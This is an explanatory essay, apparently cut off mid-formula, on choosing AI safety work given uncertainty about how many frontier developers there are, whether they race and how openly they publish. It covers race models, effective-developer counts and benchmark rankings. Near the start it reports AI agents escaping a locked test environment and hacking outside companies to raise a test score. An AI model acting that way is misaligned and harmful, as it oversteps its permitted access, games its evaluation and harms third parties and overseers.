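# Choosing AI safety work when the number of developers, the race between them and the openness of their research are uncertain

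## The decision and the three things it depends on

AI safety work aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. The people who fund it or do it have limited money or working years, and they can spend them in very different ways. A foundation with ten million dollars could fund technical research and publish the results, so that any company building AI can use them. It could pay for a larger safety team at one company. It could support the lawyers, diplomats and engineers trying to design an agreement to slow AI development. Or it could strengthen society's defences, for example by repairing vulnerable software or detecting disease outbreaks sooner. A researcher choosing a career has much the same options, as does a government.

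Which option does the most good depends largely on the development setting, meaning the conditions under which companies and governments build advanced AI. The setting has three parts: the number of developers, how hard they race, and how open they are about their work. All three are uncertain, and each can change which option is best.

### Frontier models and catastrophe

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or close to the highest capability of its day, and a frontier developer is a group able to build one. Laws need a more precise definition, so California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which AGORA (2025) reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025*, sets a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, counting later modifications of the model as well as the original run. A fixed number goes out of date as computing power grows, so the act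 requires a state department to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change it. For choosing safety work, the first, relative definition is the useful one because it picks out the developers whose next model nobody has yet tested.

The catastrophes at issue are loss of control and large-scale misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think it could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others consider the whole scenario implausible. A far smaller incident has already happened. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a locked test environment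 and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In large-scale misuse, the system obeys a user who wants to do something terrible, such as build a biological weapon or launch a crippling cyberattack.

Definitions differ on how bad an event must be to count. The Californian act requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Economists who model AI races usually mean an event that puts every developer out of business at once. An accident that only just met the legal definition would leave the developers still competing.

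### What the three parts are, and how each can reverse a choice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of a race to develop AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the first long analysis of openness.

The number of developers matters to the choice because some safety work reaches only one of them. If there are two frontier developers of equal size, a safety team at one of them covers half of all frontier systems and can tailor its methods to that company's models. With ten equal developers, the same team covers a tenth, and published research that all ten can adopt starts to look better, even if most of them adopt it badly.

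More developers also make an agreement harder to reach. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the AI company Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and each verify that the others had stopped. If every developer had to check every other one directly, three developers would form three pairs to check, and ten would form 45. A shared inspector would avoid most of that work, but someone would have to create it and all the developers would have to trust it.

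A race is a situation in which each developer goes faster, or takes fewer precautions, because it fears that a rival will get ahead. Two companies that work fast only because customers are waiting are not racing in this sense. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can do that work and stay ahead, so a funder could reasonably pay for research into slow, thorough methods. If the rival is two months behind and hurrying, the developer would lose its lead by stopping for six months, and it may well skip the work. The money would then do more for methods that add no time, or for an agreement that gives every developer the six months. Such an agreement is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up.

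Openness is how much a developer publishes. A developer may publish its model weights (the trained parameters that determine what the model does), its methods, its safety findings, or news of its progress. It can be open in some of these four ways, or in others not listed here, without being open in all of them. For example, a company can publish everything it learns about safety and still keep its weights private.

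Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case of a reversal. While a company keeps the weights private, its safety team can monitor how customers use the model, block dangerous requests and fix faults in the deployed version. Once the weights are public, anyone can download, run and alter the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, because release is irreversible and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. A bigger safety team at the original company can do little about copies that other people run. Better defences for society still help, because patched software resists attackers whichever model they use.

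### Why two developers can both hurry

Developers can all prefer to be careful and still hurry. Game theory explains this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each participant, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own choice. The idea helps predict which choices self-interested participants will settle on, but the outcome need not be good for any of them.

In an example with invented numbers, two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner. Each can be careful or hurry, and a catastrophe would make the prize worthless. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If only one hurries, it has a 90 percent chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. If both hurry, each again has an even chance of winning, but the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. A developer's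 expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning times the chance of no catastrophe.

| A developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 45 | 7 |
| Developer hurries | 63 | 25 |

A developer does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It can expect 63 rather than 45 if the rival is careful, and 25 rather than 7 if the rival hurries. So both hurry and each can expect 25, although each would prefer the 45 it would get if both were careful. Both hurrying is the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

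Economists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. Axios applied the term to the AI companies in July 2026, after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text.

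In the example, if one developer becomes careful while its rival keeps hurrying, the chance of catastrophe falls from 50 to 30 percent. But the careful developer's payoff drops from 25 to 7, so it has a strong reason to keep hurrying too. A common rule, which binds every developer at once, lowers the chance to 10 percent and leaves both developers better off, so a company can be sincere when it asks for regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who has modelled the race, told UChicago Harris, a public policy school, that firms may support rules because shared limits relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals.

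A developer that hurries also raises the risk for its rival and for everyone outside the contest, but its payoffs leave out those losses because it has no commercial reason to count them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this ignored part of the risk the hazard externality. Even a developer that correctly works out its own interest will therefore go faster than the rest of the world would want.

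Real competition involves more than one choice. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe round adds 1 unit of progress and an unsafe round adds 1.5. The race runs for at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each, which gives nine rounds on average. The company with more progress takes a prize of 100. Over nine rounds, a company that always chooses unsafe development makes 13.5 units of progress, compared with 9 for one that always chooses safe development. Within any single round, the unsafe choice has a higher payoff whatever the rival does. The drawback comes later, as a risk that builds up with each unsafe choice and falls on the company that made it, whereas the developers in the table above share the risk.

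A funder can't tell whether two developers will race just by counting them, because that also depends on the payoffs and on how the developers respond to each other over time. If the chance of catastrophe when both hurry were 90 percent instead of the table's 50, a developer facing a hurrying rival would expect 5 from hurrying and 7 from being careful, so both hurrying would no longer be an equilibrium. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. They found that at intermediate levels of risk, both racing and mutual restraint can be equilibria.

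### Safety work that happens anyway, and the value of one more unit

The setting affects both how much safety work developers do without outside help and what one more unit of a particular intervention achieves. These two effects are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to bad choices.

There is evidence that competition changes how much safety work developers do. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened a safety pledge, according to a report that June in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. It would still withhold a potentially dangerous model when it was far ahead of competitors, but it no longer promised to do so when they had nearly caught up. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole puts more of the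 pool into speed.

A funder can't decide what to buy just from knowing that safety work is in short supply. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two techniques for the two hurrying developers in the earlier example, and either technique would halve the chance of catastrophe if both developers used it. The first has no drawback for the developers, so they adopt it and keep hurrying, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 50 to 25 percent. The second is a long test, and a developer that runs it while its rival does not has only a one in ten chance of winning. Running it alone would bring a developer at most 7.5, compared with 25 for skipping it too. If the rival did run it, skipping would bring even more. Neither developer will run the test while they are racing, so funding it would not reduce the risk.

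Now suppose a common rule makes both developers careful and requires them to use whichever technique exists. Each technique then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, and the funder has no reason to prefer either. The race reduced the safety work that developers did voluntarily. It also made one technique five times as valuable as it would be under the rule and the other worthless.

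The danger of a setting is R(S), the chance of catastrophe when developers make S, the safety effort they would make without the intervention. The value of an intervention that adds x units of effort is R(S) − R(S′ + x), where S′ is the effort developers make once they know about the intervention, which can be smaller than S. If a company cuts its own safety budget by the full amount of a grant, then S′ + x equals S and the grant achieves nothing, however dangerous the setting is.

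Gan estimates both effects in a scenario that is not meant as a forecast. Three developers race from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. Requiring every developer to devote 25 percent to safety while they keep racing lowers the chance to 53.6 percent. A common rule that slows the pace of research lowers it to 4.1 percent, even with the safety share still at 5 percent. Much of the difference comes from time, because the transition takes 18 months in the race and 69 under the common rule, and safety knowledge in the model builds up each month.

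Increasing the share of computing power spent on safety also brings diminishing returns in this model. Raising it from 5 to 20 percent makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. By Gan's formula, one more percentage point adds about half as much learning at 20 percent as at 5. The value of additional safety work therefore depends partly on how much is already under way, and a neglected field can be a good choice for that reason alone, provided developers will use what it produces.

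### How the three parts affect one another

A funder cannot estimate the three parts independently. Openness, for example, can add competitors. When developers publish their methods, or even their code, groups that could not have found those methods alone can get close to the frontier, which is why Bostrom expected more developers near it in an open world. According to a Lawfare article, knowledge also leaks without publication, so a leader that speeds up often helps its rivals catch up.

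More competitors can in turn make each developer race harder, as happens in Gan's model at least when extra developers do not add to the industry's total hazard at a given pace of research. A race can also end openness, because developers have reason to hide methods that would help a rival. Bengio and colleagues find that AI companies usually limit what they disclose about their training data, for reasons that include competitive advantage, intellectual property and security. A field can therefore start open, draw in competitors, and close once those competitors become a threat.

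These are tendencies, and one of them can reverse. Gan also considers an ideal form of openness in which every developer publishes each capability finding immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so the race ends and they all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real releases are late and incomplete, and it is unclear how much of the benefit remains when they are.

Links between these conditions change the odds a funder should plan for. Suppose there is an even chance of many developers rather than few, and an overall chance of a race of 50 percent. If the two were independent, many developers and a race would occur together 25 percent of the time. If a race instead has a 75 percent chance with many developers and a 25 percent chance with few, they occur together 37.5 percent of the time. Few developers and no race is equally likely, and the two mixed cases fall to 12.5 percent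 each. A portfolio designed for the mixed cases would then have only a 25 percent chance of meeting the conditions it was designed for.

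## Counting the developers that matter

The number of AI developers depends on the rule for counting them. In late 2026 a strict rule gave three, and a loose one would have given dozens. No single rule suits every decision. A funder worried about a race to build the first very powerful system needs to count different groups from one worried about terrorists misusing a model.

### Everyone who aims at general AI

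A very loose rule is to count every project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has tried this twice. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects, which GCRI says were spread across 30 countries. Baum found them in published material, including 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings and keyword search results.

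*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries. Nearly all of the 60 percent increase from the 45 projects counted in 2017 came from better searching. The team also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. It found enough missed projects to raise the 2017 count to 70. By 2020, 13 of those 70 had stopped and 15 new ones had started.

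Both totals are lower bounds, because neither search could find a project that published nothing, and the 2020 team searched mainly in English. The undercount can be large, since the first search found less than two thirds of the projects now known to have been active in 2017.

Most of these projects were never going to reach the frontier. The largest had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. In 2020 the four largest were OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne. Even a complete list from that year would have left out Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which led the public rankings in November 2026. Anyone forecasting the number of developers therefore has to allow for newcomers.

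### Developers close to the leader

A narrower rule is to count only the developers whose best model is within a stated distance of the leader's. The distance can be measured with the Intelligence Index, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The current version is a weighted average of nine tests, with equal weight for office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The scores below date from 27 October to 18 November 2026.

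| Developer | Model | Index score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 4 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | 21 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 33 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 33 |

Three developers fall within a limit of five points. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists the same three in the same order. Raising the limit to 20 points adds Moonshot, but Meta narrowly misses it.

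SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has fallen back since the summer. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put its model level with OpenAI's best and two points behind Anthropic's, on an older version of the index. By 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, and a Google model was sixth with a score of 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). No SpaceXAI or Meta model tested by then can have scored above 50. Meta also has Muse Wonder Full, a more capable version of its model in the table.

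The leading group changes quickly. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50. By mid-July six developers did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Moonshot was third, and Google was not among the six. At the start of September, Google's best model ranked tenth, and Fortune (2026) reported that many in the industry doubted it could catch up. By the end of that month, Google had a model level with OpenAI's best. A five-point limit gives three developers in both July and November, but the third is Moonshot in July and Google in November.

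The choice of test also affects which developers appear to lead. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used tasks from fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. A funder concerned about a particular danger should look at tests of the relevant skill before relying on a general average.

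### How far behind the Chinese developers are

Published estimates of China's lag differ so much that they could support opposite decisions. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. That same month, however, Moonshot's best model scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, 21 percent below the leader's 58.

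Much of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. When most good models can answer most of the questions, their scores are close together near the top. In October Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests with harder or revised ones, and 60 percent of its index now depends on questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance. The best open-weight model, from Moonshot, was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and 12 points behind on the new one. However, Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the best models with released weights were 26 points behind. The harder tests are a better guide to a race because they measure the tasks on which the leaders are still improving.

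Estimates in months are easier to use but no more consistent. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's estimate of four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November.

A rough calculation from the index falls between them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already on the index on 4 September, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows its successor scoring 5 points higher on 17 November. At that rate, about 2 points a month, Moonshot's 12-point gap in October equals six months of progress, and DeepSeek and Z.ai's 26-point gap about thirteen. But progress is uneven. Google's September model scored 23 points more than its last comparable one, so a developer can close a gap of several months with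 a single release.

A lag of this kind is the time since the leader had the rival's present capability. It is also not quite the same as a lead, which is the time the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. If the lag is six months, a rival that copies well could catch up to that level in three, while one that runs short of chips might take a year.

### Models that nobody outside can test

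Rankings of public models leave out models that developers have not yet released. Google's chief executive, for example, had promised a flagship model for June 2026, but in early September the company still had nothing better on the market than a low-cost model. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google had equalled OpenAI with a model it was offering only to selected users. Google must have been close to that level while it ranked tenth. Anyone who counted developers from the public table in the first week of September would have left out one that was about to rejoin the leaders.

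Unreleased models can also make the leading group look larger than it is. Suppose the three leaders each have an internal model, and that Anthropic's is 12 points better than its public one while OpenAI's and Google's are each 3 points better than theirs. Anthropic's real lead over the other two would be 12 and 13 points, compared with 3 and 4 points in the public scores. With a five-point limit, the leading group would then have one developer instead of three. These figures are invented, and OpenAI or Google could just as well have the stronger internal model. A count from public scores should therefore be treated as uncertain by at least one or two developers in each direction.

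Whether to count internal models depends on the danger. A developer can use a powerful model for its own research, or lose control of it, before any customer has access. Internal models count for those risks, and outsiders need evidence from inside the companies to count them. Criminals who buy access to a model can use only what is on sale.

### Computing power and data centres

Another rule counts developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations they use to train a model. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is an example. This kind of rule appeals to lawmakers because a company knows its own figure before it starts training, and nobody has to test what the model can do. But over time, developers well behind the frontier also cross a fixed threshold, and companies seldom publish their figures, so outsiders have to estimate them.

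Training compute also leaves out efficiency and the computing power a model uses when it answers, both of which affect capability. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described Chinese developers getting more out of less computing power, so they would rank lower by compute than by test scores. With the same training run, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

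Counting the owners of large data centres gives yet another list, but it is plainly wrong as a count of today's frontier developers. It includes Amazon and Microsoft, although neither has a model in the table above. A strict ownership rule could also leave out the two highest-ranked developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, because they have rented much of their computing power from other companies.

Ownership of computing power is more useful for judging which developers could recover. Meta released no new model for a year after a disappointing one in April 2025, then returned with the fourth-best model on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Google recovered within a month of ranking tenth. Both own very large data centres and have other businesses to pay for them. A start-up that fell as far behind might have lost its investors before it could recover. It therefore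 makes sense to keep a company with that much computing power on the list of possible competitors even when its current model is poor.

### The effective number of developers

A plain count treats a giant and a minnow alike. The effective number of developers corrects for this by giving less weight to the small ones. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

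Suppose four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the computing power used to train frontier models. The squares of these shares, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, add up to 0.30, and one divided by 0.30 is about 3.3. The four developers are therefore as concentrated as 3.3 equal ones would be. Competition regulators use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to judge whether a merger would leave a market with too few firms.

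The effective number responds strongly to changes among the largest developers. If the two largest merged, the shares would be 70, 20 and 10 percent and the effective number would fall from 3.3 to about 1.9. If the two smallest merged instead, it would fall only to 2.9. If the smallest split into ten companies with 1 percent each, the plain count would rise from 4 to 13, but the effective number would rise only to 3.4.

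The shares must be of something that can be added across developers, such as computing power, research staff or sales. Index scores are unsuitable because two models that score 30 are not equivalent to one that scores 60. Computing power is a reasonable choice for analyzing a race because it limits how many experiments a developer can run. The effective number of developers is a bad guide to misuse because a company with 1 percent of the computing power could still release a dangerous model.

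### What adds developers

Published methods make it easier for developers to catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, had a design close to that of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had described in a technical report seven months earlier. A year later Moonshot was third on the Intelligence Index. It had clearly done a lot of its own work by then, but it had not needed to start from scratch.

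A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Osmonbekov reported that US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, although analysts did not think distillation was the only reason for the companies' progress. The rival's model has to exist before anyone can train on its outputs, so distillation is likely to add developers just behind the leader but unlikely to produce a new leader.

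Employees take knowledge with them when they leave, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in early 2025. By November 2026 the company had released a small open-weight model that scored 20 on the index. Founding a company is evidently much easier than reaching the frontier, so a funder should wait to see a start-up's models before counting it.

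States can keep a developer going when private investors would not. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, was one of the six developers above 50 points in July 2026. In March 2025 it had raised money from state-owned investors in the Chinese cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. That money may not have been decisive, but governments that want a national champion have a reason to support a developer that is losing money. As a result, developers exit less often than they would in an ordinary market.

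### What removes them

The cost of computing power is the most obvious pressure towards fewer developers. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Very few organisations could match that. Efficient methods reduce this pressure, as the Chinese developers have shown, but don't remove it, because a richer rival can adopt the same methods and run them on more chips.

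Governments can deliberately make the shortage worse. Ahmed named American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. If those measures work, the number of developers within a few months of the leader will fall even if no company closes.

A merger reduces the count only when both companies are in it. SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026, which changed the owner of a frontier developer but not the number of developers. A merger between two of the top three would lower the count, and some people have proposed deliberately combining frontier projects to reduce racing. Government takeover is still hypothetical for the developers in the table. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government AGI projects in 2020. But the three leading developers are all American companies, so if the US government combined them, the count would fall from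 three to one.

Automated research could also reduce the number of developers that matter. Suppose a leader builds an AI that makes its research one and a half times as fast, and its rival is six months behind. When the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has done further work that would have taken nine months at the old speed, so the gap in capability has grown by half. But if the rival then gets the same speed-up, it can do that work in six months, so it is still six months behind. A limit in index points might therefore exclude the rival while a limit in months includes it. The lag in months grows only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more chips to run its automated researchers on.

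Anthropic's lead in the public scores did not grow steadily during 2026. Its lead over the next developer was four points in June, one in July, two in August, one in October and three in November. The scores come from several versions of the index and exclude internal models, so they are weak evidence about what automated research will do later. They do count against the idea that automated research had already put one developer far ahead on the open market.

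### From a count to a probability

To estimate how many developers will matter, a funder can first write down the danger and the critical time, meaning the period in which the number of developers will affect the outcome. For a race, that might be the year in which some company first builds an AI able to do most AI research without help. The funder can then choose the rule that fits and use it to count today's developers, including any likely to have a strong unreleased model. After adjusting for the forces above, the funder can assign probabilities to one developer, two to five, and more than five, making sure they add up to 100 percent.

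In a race to be first, with the critical time in the next two or three years, the developers that matter are those within about six months of the leader. There are now three or four. For most of the period since late 2022, one or two developers held the top of the index, and Artificial Analysis (2025) counted four there in the third quarter of 2025. The six developers of July 2026 did not all keep up. A reasonable starting estimate would be a 25 percent chance of one developer, 65 percent of two to five and 10 percent of more than five. The chance of one is well above zero because a government takeover, a merger or a hidden lead could each produce that outcome. It should be higher still for someone who expects automated research to favour the company with the most chips.

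Misuse requires a wider count, because a developer's model can be used to do harm even if the developer never leads the race. Suppose any model as capable as today's leader can give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. A company nine months behind has little chance of being first, but in nine months it will have such a model too. If its safeguards are poor, an attacker can use its model instead of the better-protected ones at the three leading companies. The funder should therefore count every developer likely to pass the dangerous level during the period the funder cares about, whatever the developer's rank.

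If the period is two years, the count probably includes all seven developers in the table and SpaceXAI. Over a dozen others were only months behind the leaders in late 2025. The probability that the count is more than five seems to be at least 90 percent. If any of these developers releases a model's weights, the number of people able to misuse that model is larger still.

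## Working out what an extra competitor does to risk

Once a funder has estimated how many developers will matter, it still has to work out how each additional one changes the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has yet finished a race to build very powerful AI, so the best guides are formal models of how self-interested developers would behave under stated rules. In three of these models, more competitors usually mean more risk, but in a fourth, risk is highest with two. The disagreement comes from a few assumptions that a funder can compare with the real industry.

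### When only the winner's precautions matter

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n developers competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c (its skill at building AI) and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects this probability, because the other developers never finish.

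Enmity, written e, measures how much developers mind losing to each other. A developer gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. At e = 0 a developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The last quantity, µ, sets how much capability matters. Each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so when µ is large the most capable developer usually wins, and when µ is small a developer can win by taking fewer safety precautions.

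Suppose no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, every developer faces the same choice, so they all pick the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, consider one developer that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

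- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth se, because with probability s the AI works and the developer gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is therefore εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is therefore ε/n.

The developers stop changing their precautions when the gain equals the cost:

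se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) if µ is below en. If µ is en or more, a developer loses at least as much as it gains from its first cut in safety, so every developer stays completely safe and the probability of disaster is zero.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, the probability is 50 percent for two developers, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. Adding a developer doesn't change what each one gains by cutting corners, but it reduces the harm each can expect from doing so. A developer's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and one of five equal developers expects to win only a fifth of the time.

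The effect of an extra developer gets smaller as the number grows. A third developer adds 17 percentage points to the risk, while a sixth adds 3. In the formula, n appears only in the product en, so four developers with an enmity of 0.5 pose the same risk as two with an enmity of 1. A funder that can't reduce the number of developers could therefore get the same benefit by making them less hostile to each other.

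Adding developers can reduce risk if each one knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A developer with capability c then chooses safety level s = c/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if c is above en − e + 1. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, a developer takes risks if its capability is below 1.5 when there are two developers, and below 3 when there are five. Any single developer is therefore more likely to take risks when there are five.

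But the most capable developer always wins in this version, so a disaster can happen only if all of them are weak. The chance that both of two developers fall below 1.5 is 9 percent, and the chance that all five fall below 3 is about 8 percent. When that happens, the best of five is usually closer to the threshold than the best of two and so takes more care, which makes its average chance of causing a disaster one in six instead of one in three. The overall risk is 3 percent for two developers and about 1.3 percent for five.

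This exception is a poor reason to welcome new competitors into a dangerous race. If capability matters less, with µ = 1 and the same enmity, the risk is 56 percent with two developers and 72 percent with five. At that enmity, five developers are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8. The exception also disappears if enmity rises to 1 while µ stays at 5, because the risk is then 5 percent with two developers and 17 percent with five. When all developers know each other's capabilities, extra developers always increase the risk.

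The main practical difficulty is that nobody has measured µ, which compares the importance of skill with that of corner-cutting. In the version where developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own, five developers with an enmity of 1 have an 80 percent chance of disaster at µ = 1 and no chance at µ = 5. A funder can trust the direction of the result more than any of these percentages. The model also assumes that complete safety is possible and that no losing developer can cause a catastrophe, and both assumptions look optimistic.

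### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model developers as choosing between spending on speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety, which delays its arrival. According to UChicago Harris (2026), they assume that developers see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic.

A much simpler, invented example shows why splitting the same pool of computing power among more developers shifts more of it towards speed. An industry has 100 units of computing power. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all the units used for speed. The chance of catastrophe is the fraction of the 100 units used for speed, and a catastrophe makes the prize worthless. Two developers with 50 units each will settle on using 25 each for speed, which makes the chance of catastrophe 50 percent. If one of them moved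 another unit to speed, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 51 percent, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 50 to 49 percent, so it would gain nothing.

Now suppose four developers have 25 units each and also start by spending half on speed. If one moves another unit to speed, its chance of winning rises from 25 to about 26.5 percent, a proportional gain of 6 percent, while the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by 2 percent of its value, as before. Moving the unit is therefore worthwhile for that developer, and for the others too. They stop only when 75 of the 100 units go to speed, which makes the chance of catastrophe 75 percent. The industry has no more computing power than before, but each developer has less to lose from the shared risk and more to gain by taking its rivals' chances of winning.

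Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. The expected value of reaching AGI is positive for a developer below that size and negative above it, yet developers race even when it is negative. Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would affect a developer whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the developer that builds it safely, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every developer, including those that dropped out. If the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent, the developer that reaches AGI first can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. A developer that loses to a rival can expect −60, so winning is still better than losing. At a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, the winner could expect +20. The critical market size in this example is therefore the number of developers at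 which competition pushes the chance of catastrophe past 50 percent.

The reasoning works only if somebody else is likely to build AGI anyway. A developer that could prevent AGI by quitting should quit, because it would then expect 0 instead of −20. When there are many rivals, no single developer can prevent AGI by quitting.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, which treats development as an investment that a company can make now or postpone. The paper finds a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which competition forces companies to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. This contradicts the hope, familiar from nuclear deterrence, that a large enough shared danger will make rivals hold back.

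The critical size matters to a funder because what developers would accept depends on whether they are above or below it. Below it, they may want a slower and safer race but would lose something if nobody ever built AGI. Above it, they would all be better off if nobody did, so even a purely selfish developer has a reason to support a binding stop. The critical size is hard to estimate because it must depend on how much developers value winning and how dangerous speed is.

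The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is the model's weak point for judging new entrants. It fits a company that splits in two, and it roughly fits a period when chip factories can't increase production, because an entrant's chips must then come from another developer's supply. It fits less well if the entrant's investors pay for new data centres and there are enough chips to fill them. The industry then has more to spend on both speed and safety, and in this model extra resources can lower the risk when there are few developers.

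### A model in which two is the worst number

A year earlier, Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, had reached a different conclusion about the number of developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* models N developers that each choose how tightly to restrict their AI. A less restricted system is a stronger product, but beyond some unknown level of freedom, an AI causes a catastrophe for everyone. The least restricted system therefore determines the risk.

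A developer that is stricter about safety than the loosest one loses competitive strength without making anyone safer, so they all end up equally loose, at a level that depends on the developer most eager to win. A developer gets π for winning, 0 for losing and −1 in a catastrophe. Another parameter, α, sets how much competitive strength affects who wins. When α is near zero, every developer has about the same chance, and when it is very large, the strongest almost always wins.

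In an example where risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ))

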